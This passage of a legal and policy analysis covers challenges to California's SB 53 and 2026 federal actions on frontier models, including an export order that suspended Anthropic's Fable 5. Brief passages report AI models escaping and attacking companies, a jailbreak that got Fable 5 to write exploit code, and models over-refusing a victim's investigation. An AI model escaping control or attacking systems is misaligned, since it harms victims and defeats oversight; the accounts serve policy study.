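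The theory applies poorly to SB 53, because that law does not prescribe what a model should answer. A developer might promise in its safety framework that its model will refuse to help with weapons, but an open refusal does not mislead the person who made the request. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so on this point it has the same purpose as the FTC's law.

### Preemption without a federal statute

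A state law can conflict with a federal statute only if Congress has enacted one. The Supreme Court made this point in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988). Oil companies argued that Congress, by letting federal oil price controls expire, had chosen a free market that Puerto Rico could not disturb with its own rules. The Court rejected the argument. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that there is no preemption "without a constitutional text or a federal statute to assert it".

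Like the free market that the oil companies wanted to protect, the administration's preference for light regulation may be good policy, but Congress has not enacted it. The FCC could not easily fill the gap with a regulation, because its powers cover telecommunications. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who called an attempt to stretch those powers to AI "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Therefore, a claim that SB 53 conflicts with federal law would probably fail for now.

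### Burdens on interstate commerce

Trump also complains in the order that some states regulate beyond their borders. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce in certain ways even when Congress has done nothing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that this rule, known as the dormant commerce clause, invalidates some state AI laws.

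The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so out-of-state farmers would have to make most of the changes. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge to the law, holding that a state law is not automatically invalid because it affects how businesses operate elsewhere, and that the dormant commerce clause mainly prohibits deliberate discrimination against out-of-state competitors.

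SB 53 does not discriminate in this way, and many of the companies it burdens are Californian. A challenger would need to rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Six justices in the pork case thought courts could still do this, so the argument has some chance. But the law in *Pike* required a company to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona to protect the reputation of local growers, and the Court distinguished it from safety laws. SB 53 is a safety law, and much of it requires developers to publish and follow plans that the leading ones had already written. Andreessen Horowitz doubts that laws of this kind make anyone much safer. Bullock replies that this is a policy judgment, which courts usually leave to legislators.

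### Foreign affairs

None of these theories amounts to a rule that national security is the federal government's responsibility alone. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, came close to proposing one when he told the House Judiciary Committee that only the federal government is responsible for matters affecting the country's economic and political stability, and that states may not step in when it fails to act. His is a serious argument about how a federation should work, but it reverses the usual legal starting point that states can protect public safety without federal permission.

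The Constitution bars states from making treaties and, unless Congress consents, from keeping troops in peacetime. It does not similarly bar them from setting safety rules for private companies whose products could endanger the country. The courts have come closest to imposing such a bar in a few cases about state laws that interfered with foreign affairs.

#### Judging foreign governments

*Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) concerned an Oregon resident whose heirs lived in East Germany. Oregon let foreigners abroad inherit only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would not confiscate the inheritance. To apply these conditions, state judges had to assess how communist governments worked and whether to believe their officials. The Supreme Court ruled against Oregon because the state was intruding on foreign affairs. The Court did not rely on a conflict with any treaty or statute,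 and it ruled this way even though the federal government had said that the law did not unduly interfere with foreign relations in this case.

A challenger could cite *Zschernig* against SB 53 even if Congress passes nothing. But California officials do not have to evaluate a foreign government to enforce SB 53. They collect reports and check whether a developer followed its own safety plan, and the same duties apply wherever the developer comes from. The person who misuses a model may well be a foreign spy, but the state regulates the company, not the spy's government. A state law that banned Chinese models because of how China is governed would be much more vulnerable to this challenge.

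The Court could have extended this doctrine in the Burma case, *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). A federal appeals court had ruled against Massachusetts partly for interfering in foreign affairs. The Supreme Court agreed with the result but relied only on the sanctions Congress had passed, leaving the broader question open. *Crosby* would therefore threaten SB 53 only if Congress created a federal system for frontier models and gave the president discretion over how to run it.

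#### A California disclosure law that lost

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more troubling for California because it involved a disclosure law. The state required insurers to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their families could claim unpaid money. President Clinton made agreements with European governments that favored voluntary settlement through an international process, and his administration warned that California's law could undermine that process. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the law was preempted, although the agreements did not expressly preempt state law.

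The Justice Department could make a similar argument against SB 53. The federal government relies on voluntary testing agreements with AI developers, while California makes disclosure compulsory. If the president's preference for cooperation could defeat California's insurance law, it might also defeat SB 53.

Clinton's policy, however, was part of formal agreements with other countries, while the federal testing program is an arrangement with companies that are mostly American. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let President George W. Bush make Texas courts comply with an international court's judgment. It treated *Garamendi* as one of a narrow set of cases about agreements to settle legal claims involving foreign governments or their citizens.

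California also has a stronger interest in SB 53 than it had in *Garamendi*, because SB 53 is meant to prevent the deaths of residents, and few state interests are stronger or more traditional. In *Garamendi*, the Court considered the state's interest in old European insurance policies weak, and suggested that a stronger or more traditional interest might require a clearer conflict with federal policy.

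This could change if the president made an agreement with other countries about frontier models. If the United States and China agreed to keep certain safety incidents confidential, and California then required a developer to publish one, the state's position would be much weaker than it is now. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by keeping incident reports confidential and letting developers redact their published documents for national security.

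#### How California courts have used the doctrine

A company challenging SB 53 would probably sue in California, where federal appeals go to the Ninth Circuit. That court has been fairly willing to apply the foreign affairs doctrine. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a California law that gave victims of the Armenian genocide and their heirs more time to sue over insurance policies. States normally regulate insurance, but the judges concluded that the law's real purpose was to help people harmed by particular foreign events.

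SB 53 should pass this test, since it is about public safety in substance as well as in name. However, California politicians would make the law easier to challenge if they presented it as a tool of international AI policy.

The first Trump administration used the foreign affairs doctrine against California in a suit over the state's agreement with Quebec to link their markets for carbon emissions permits. A federal judge rejected the claim in 2020. SB 53 involves no agreement with a foreign government, so it should be easier to defend. The emergency shutdown power that state agencies recommended in November 2026 would be riskier, because California would interfere directly with a federal operation if it tried to shut down a model that the military was using abroad.

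### Compelled speech

Free speech is probably the most immediate legal threat to SB 53, because companies can already sue over it and a case about a related California law is on appeal. When a state makes a company publish information, it is regulating the company's speech, and the First Amendment limits how it can do that. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might use:

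- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that dictates what someone must say. The law has to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws pass.
- The ***Central Hudson*** test, from a 1980 case, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The ***Zauderer*** test, from a 1985 case, is the easiest to pass. The state may require a business to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and reasonably related to a substantial government interest, as long as the requirement is not too burdensome.

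In the pending case, xAI is challenging AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. In a passage quoted by Reason (2026), he reasoned that the summaries are commercial speech because they help people choose between competing models. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the one that is easier for the state to meet, and warned that xAI might still win later.

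Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of xAI's case at the November 18 hearing. They cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had not ruled by November 28. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* points out that the court's reasoning could endanger similar laws even if xAI loses.

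SB 53's requirement to publish a frontier AI framework is easier to defend under the First Amendment than its requirement to publish summaries of catastrophic risk. A framework describes the company's own safety practices, and the Ninth Circuit has suggested that a state can make companies disclose policies they already have. The summaries call for judgments, and the same court blocked a law that made online businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful content. A developer could also argue that the summaries are not commercial speech, because someone choosing a coding assistant does not need an assessment of biological weapons risk.

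California could reply that the law on harmful content made companies judge other people's speech, while SB 53 requires them to describe the dangers of their own products. The state also does not tell them what to conclude.

The First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so if this challenge succeeded, it would not show that Congress should regulate instead. Because the draft federal bill borrows from SB 53, a ruling against California's requirements could also invalidate the federal ones.

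### Conditions on federal money

Congress can use money to influence state laws it does not directly override. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states that allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. The condition was clear and related to highway safety, and states could realistically refuse it. The Court later decided in *NFIB v. Sebelius* that threatening to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding was coercive.

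In both cases Congress had set the condition, whereas under the 2025 order agencies would add an AI condition to broadband money that Congress had already allocated among the states. The White House argues that conflicting state AI laws could hold back applications that need fast internet, and therefore the broadband program. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since a law about AI transparency has almost no effect on whether a company can lay cable. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against a similar attempt to attach immigration conditions to transportation grants.

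States would still face a difficult lawsuit. The broadband statute generally lets courts overturn the agency's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct, and it is unclear whether states could get around that limit. The threat of losing the money may also influence states without a ruling, particularly smaller ones. New Hampshire is waiting for nearly $200 million, according to Keith, and its legislators might prefer to avoid a long fight. California can better afford to lose the money, and SB 53 would remain in force even if it did.

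### The case for one national rule

The order has legal problems, but its goal may still be right. In *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House argues that varying state laws create an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". According to the order, complying with 50 sets of rules is especially hard for start-ups and could cause the country to lose its lead over foreign rivals.

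This argument is less convincing for current frontier safety laws, because their definitions nearly match and few start-ups are large enough to be subject to most of the duties. It would be much stronger if states began to set their own technical standards, as California's agencies recommended in November 2026.

State attorneys general object to losing their own laws before there are federal rules to replace them. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 wrote to congressional leaders opposing a ban on state AI laws. They argued that states can respond quickly to new harms, and were mainly concerned about dangers to consumers and children. They did not object to federal regulation itself, since Bonta and other attorneys general later asked Congress for it. EPIC likewise accused the FTC of trying to stop laws that state legislators passed to protect consumers.

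Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, told his followers on TikTok that he supports a national framework but wants Congress to write it after open debate. Until then, he thinks states should be free to protect their residents. His position is close to Anthropic's in 2024. The main weakness of using lawsuits to get a national rule is that a court can strike down a state law but cannot write a federal one. If the Justice Department defeated SB 53 in court, developers would no longer have to report critical safety incidents to California, and they would have no equivalent duty to report them to the federal government.

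## Federal security action on frontier models in 2026

While the administration was fighting state AI laws, it also began to intervene in the release of frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a classified process for judging how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are. Ten days later the Commerce Department's use of export controls took one of the world's most capable models offline. These actions are the best evidence so far of what the federal government can do about catastrophic risks that a state cannot, and of the problems that arise when it acts without a statute written for the purpose.

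### Mythos and the change in Washington

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it could detect very complicated flaws and work out how to exploit them, which greatly reduces the time a hacker needs to launch an attack. By June, Anthropic credited the model with finding thousands of flaws. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, for defensive use.

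The administration had until then favored light regulation. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Mythos announcement set off the process that led to the June executive order. Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). Trump was about to sign a draft in late May, with AI executives invited to the ceremony, but canceled the signing after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it overnight. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

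Trump signed a revised version on June 2. Lennett found the two texts nearly identical, except that the government review period had shrunk from 90 days to 30. On June 3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate committee that the only change was a shorter deadline for setting up a new cybersecurity clearinghouse. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who had seen a draft, called the final order "watered-down" and thought a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

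### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The text of the order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create two things. One is a classified set of tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The other is a voluntary framework for developers, which works as follows:

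1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other defense officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
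4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days end when the partners get early access, so the public may have to wait longer. For example, if a developer planned to give its new model to a group of banks on October 1, the government could start testing it on September 1, and the general release might come in November.

NIST has only a small role. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, when they design the tests and the framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult NIST before classifying a particular model. Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that this decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body like NIST. Axios' *AI+ Government* pointed out that the order does not mention CAISI, the federal institute that had been testing models since the Biden administration.

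Trump also included a clause under which nothing in the section on frontier models may "be construed to authorize" a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model. This prevents agencies from using the section to create a licensing system, but another clause leaves their existing legal powers untouched. The licensing clause is therefore narrower than a ban on licensing, although people often describe it as one, and the difference became important within two weeks.

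| Task | Due | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|
| A clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | July 2 | Agencies launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14 |
| Help for state and local authorities in getting cybersecurity tools | July 2 | Source of funding unclear in July |
| Classified tests and a threshold | August 1 | Not public |
| A voluntary framework for early access | August 1 | Finished, but apparently still unpublished |

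Gold Eagle lets AI companies, utilities, banks and government engineers coordinate so that they do not all search for the same flaws. Officials declined to name the companies involved (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, considered the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide which flaws to fix first.

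The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would get the details.

People briefed on White House meetings about the framework told Axios that it does not clearly define a "state-of-the-art" model or a national security risk (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment and log who used it. A range of officials would conduct the review, rather than a single office.

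The framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. This is a large gap because nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas the developer of a closed model can withdraw it or repair its safeguards.

At least one company has used the process. CBS News reported in September that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model, and that Sam Altman called the review "productive". Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or disclose who took part. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished.

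### The order against Fable 5

Soon after Trump signed the order, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck argued that a president could not go beyond voluntary review without Congress. He saw no obvious basis in existing national security law for requiring companies to submit their models (SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*). The Commerce Department tried using a different law shortly afterward.

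On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was released to the public with smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

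Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The explanation came out over the following days. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had been testing Fable 5 and found a way to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told the government what the researchers had found.

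Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But its claim about other models is specific enough for outside experts to check if they have the Amazon report, and the government has published no evidence against it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the order prevented serious attacks or responded to a minor flaw.

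The government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, and Anthropic had openly said it expected people to find some jailbreaks. If officials considered any successful jailbreak unacceptable, they could have told the company then.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 he let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that he linked this decision to commitments from Anthropic. The company had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it blocked harmless coding requests more often too. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick warnings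 about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research.

### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

The Commerce Department can send a company a private "is informed" letter stating that a particular export needs a license. These letters usually concern cases such as the sale of chipmaking equipment to a named buyer in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes the Anthropic letter as an ordinary tool but its breadth as unprecedented.

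Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A department regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

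The law firm found three parts of this reasoning new:

- **The model as an export.** A Biden administration rule had covered model weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as a controlled technology.
- **Use as an export.** A customer in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not a copy of the model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the position that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none.
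- **Every foreigner.** The regulation concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, but the letter covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian spy.

Mayer Brown accepted that the risk of foreign intelligence services using such a model had a basis in public facts, but questioned whether the law allowed so broad a response.

On June 18, four House members from both parties raised another legal problem when they asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before identifying an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo (2026)). They also asked whether it had evaluated other companies' models against the same standard. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the department lifted it less than three weeks after issuing it, so a court may never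 decide whether it was legal.

Export law is also poorly suited to the danger because it let the government exclude foreigners but not Americans who might misuse the model. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities. A developer able to check them could obey a similar order and still serve an American who wanted to attack a hospital.

### A licensing system in practice

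On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model generally only after the administration approved it in July. Critics concluded that the United States now in effect had a licensing system. Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, had already made this argument on June 16, and people with quite different politics agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, told Semafor that the result looked more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden.

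The description seems fair for the summer of 2026. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but the government had just taken a competitor's product off the market. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was especially concerned about favoritism, because a president could secretly approve one company's model and delay a rival's. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had designated it a supply chain risk in February. Just Security notes that some people suspected the administration of singling the company out. No published evidence shows this, but such a suspicion is hard to disprove when a government does not explain its decisions.

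The Center for American Progress also conceded that the order against Anthropic might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wanted Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic similarly thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

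PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked the government to lift the controls and adopt a new process for assessing risk. While defenders lacked access to the models, attackers could use whatever else was available.

In August, five Democratic senators, including Warner, made an economic version of this complaint (Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026)). They argued that even justified interventions do harm when the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", because customers will turn to Chinese models that the US government cannot shut off overnight. Their main evidence was that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order. This suggests that investors expected customers to switch, but it doesn't show that many customers did.

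The company that OpenAI's escaped models attacked in July was a better example for the senators. It had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models kept refusing to help. Stricter safeguards like those Anthropic added to satisfy the government could make such refusals more common.

### The NSA and the cryptography discoveries

Another federal intervention became public in early December. OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, the procedures computers use to keep data secret and verify each other's identity, and had reported those weaknesses to the government. The New York Times reported that the NSA then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. According to heise's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted only small, tightly defined teams to continue the work,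 in close coordination with it.

Heise, citing the Financial Times, reports that the request followed an unpublished discovery, separate from the theoretical results Anthropic had released that week. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate danger. The White House likewise saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). On December 2, American security agencies called for rapid upgrades to government and private systems.

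In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they were consulting the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not announce a pause, and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries" (AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026)). Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws* said the statement appeared to confirm that the companies' tests were continuing.

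This episode supports federal control much better than the Fable order does. Few state officials could judge whether a flaw in a widely used protocol was real, or knew which military systems depended on it. Sharing the details with 50 state offices would have increased the risk of a leak with each one. A federal agency could also exchange information with its British counterpart. However, the federal government learned of the weaknesses only because the companies chose to report them, and it apparently asked for restraint instead of ordering it. A less cooperative company could have published its findings or kept them to itself.

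### What the federal government can do that states cannot

The events of 2026 support, at least for some tasks, Anthropic's 2024 view that catastrophic AI risks are in theory best handled federally. The NSA knows which software flaws foreign governments exploit and how, so it can compare a model's abilities with real attacks. States have no similar information. The Commerce Department controls exports, which no state can do.

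The federal government also acted quickly, stopping public access to Fable 5 three days after its release. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI about four months after the company's models attacked Hugging Face, and SB 53 would have let him seek only a fine. A state with an emergency shutdown power, which California's agencies have recommended, could act faster than California did. Someone would still have to warn the state of the danger, and in June the warning went to the federal government.

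But a fast decision is valuable only if it is sound, and the administration has published too little to show that this one was. No statute required officials to give reasons, hear the company or apply one standard to all developers, so they apparently did these things only as far as they chose to. The federal government stopped a model without stating a rule that other companies could follow, whereas California's SB 53 sets clear public duties but provides no power to stop a dangerous model.

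The order's focus on hacking is another limitation. The NSA's tests and threshold cover only cyber abilities, so a model could be very good at helping someone grow a pathogen and still not count as a covered frontier model. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had stopped several potential attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. CAISI continued to test models for biological dangers under its own agreements, but the order attached no consequences to the results.

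A later agreement partly covers biology. On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

- monitor their models for risks that include cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats;
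- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently;
- give a committee of independent directors oversight of the whole system.

On December 3 the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by January 31, 2027. If they meet this schedule, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires annual audits. But Trump called the accord only morally binding, and the Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. From 2028, Illinois will be able to sue a company that skips its audit, a power the accord does not give the federal government.

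The accord also has the NSA both set and apply the cyber threshold. If the agency set it too high, a dangerous model could reach the public without review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists further gaps in a voluntary system: developers may decline to take part, or the review may be too short to find the risk.

### Why a state cannot borrow a secret threshold

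Anthropic had expected California to turn federal guidance into state rules, which requires a document that officials can read and quote. The NSA has a good reason to keep some of its tests secret, because a realistic test of hacking ability may draw on flaws that the agency knows about and the software's maker does not. But states cannot use the threshold in their laws if it is secret.

Suppose California wanted to require developers to take extra precautions against theft of any model above the NSA's threshold. State officials could not write the threshold into a regulation. A company that had not gone through the federal review could not tell whether the regulation applied to it, and a judge could not check whether the company had violated it.

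California might try to avoid this by applying the regulation to any model that the NSA director had designated, without mentioning the threshold. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers, so a company might know its own result. But the company would not have to tell California, and the federal review's confidentiality terms might forbid it to. Such a rule would also discourage companies from volunteering for the review, because a developer that did not take part would never be designated and would avoid the state's duties. It would also leave a state decision entirely to a federal official, and Oklahoma's highest court struck down that state's wage law for doing so.

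Some channels exist for sharing classified information with states. In 2010, President Obama's Executive Order 13549 set up a security clearance program for state and local officials. Clearances normally go up to the Secret level, but a federal agency can sponsor an official for higher access if the job requires it. States also run fusion centers, created after the September 11, 2001, attacks, where state and federal staff share information about threats. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, helps run one.

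These channels let a state official learn classified information but not use it openly. A cleared employee in Sacramento might learn that foreign hackers were trying to steal a particular company's weights, and the state could then look more closely at how that company protects them. But the employee could not quote the intelligence in a regulation or show it to the company's lawyers in an ordinary lawsuit. Clearances are therefore more helpful for deciding what to investigate than for writing rules. Federal officials also decide what a state employee needs to know.

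Executive Order 14409 treats states mainly as possible victims of attacks. It requires CISA to help them get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", which a county could use to search its own software for flaws. This can help states protect the courts, hospitals and benefit systems they run, especially if encryption needs replacing. But it gives state regulators no information about the models they supervise. The Congressional Research Service also found it unclear who would pay for the expanded tools and services.

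### Proposals for published criteria

The most direct remedy is for the federal government to publish whatever it safely can. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer to their questions about standards and legal authority, with a classified annex if necessary. The same format would suit the threshold. A public document could describe the kinds of ability that matter and the safeguards they call for, and the annex could hold the test questions and exact scores. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the NSA's classified process with the European Union's AI Act, which has public criteria for its risk categories.

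The NSA showed that it can work this way when it helped NIST and CISA write the public October practices for incidents involving AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the agencies drew partly on CAISSI's experience running secure tests of frontier models.

In October the Federation of American Scientists proposed two improvements to the order. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centers have secure facilities and staff who already work with the agencies, and they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, so the government would get a second opinion while keeping its secrets. The assessments would take more time and money, which the federation considers manageable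 because the centers already have defense contracts.

The other proposal is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for who can be a trusted partner. At present, nobody outside the process can tell why one bank gets a powerful model early and another does not. A state could use these criteria, for instance by requiring developers to give early access to models with weak safeguards only to organizations that meet the criteria. But the criteria would not define which models are dangerous, and the NSA's threshold would stay classified under this plan.

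Mayer Brown's suggestion would help states more with the threshold. Once the Commerce Department has worked out which technical features concern it, it could publish them as an export control in a category reserved for newly identified technologies. Developers would then know the threshold, and a state legislature could adopt the same one. But the features would have to be specific enough to apply without revealing how the government tests for them.

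A state could also use industry criteria. After the Fable episode, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much skill it needs, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because other models could do the same things. California could use a finished version to require reports of severe jailbreaks before anyone is hurt, which would partly close the gap in SB 53's definition of an incident. State officials would need to check the scale carefully because the companies that wrote it would also be reporting under it.

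## What Congress has tried since 2024 and how long it has taken

In August 2024, Anthropic doubted that Congress would legislate before serious misuse of AI became possible. More than two years later, Congress has not passed a law requiring frontier developers to take safety precautions or report incidents. It has considered several bills. The latest would settle some questions that the order against Fable 5 left open, such as who may stop a dangerous model and on what evidence.

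### From the institute to the moratorium

Congress first tried to write the federal AI Safety Institute into law. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill to do so, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in July 2024. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in September. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Neither would have imposed safety duties on developers, but either would have made it harder for the Trump administration to redirect the institute.

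In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety rules to replace them. Supporters later offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but on July 1 the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1. By then almost no senator was willing to defend a moratorium without federal safety rules. The vote is weaker evidence of how senators would treat preemption combined with such rules, since the bill did not include any.

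Supporters of a moratorium then turned to the annual defense bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. Opponents strongly objected in a November 26 letter to the leaders of both parties (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). The attempt failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026), and in December Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

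In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which was much stricter than any state law. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy testing program before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without doing so. The department runs the nation's nuclear weapons laboratories, so the testers would have the classified knowledge that OpenAI had said states lacked. The bill does not appear to have come to a vote.

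On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey from that year in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the obstacle to a federal law was in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes and neither party had that many. The Washington Legal Foundation concluded that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise.

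### The June draft

According to Bullock, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On June 4, 2026, they published a 269-page draft for comment. It would give Trahan federal safety rules in exchange for the limits on state safety rules that Obernolte wanted.

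The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would make CAISI a regulator. Bullock explains that CAISI would move out of NIST but stay in the Commerce Department. It would license auditors, write rules for them and receive incident reports. The draft authorizes $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress gives CAISI now, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

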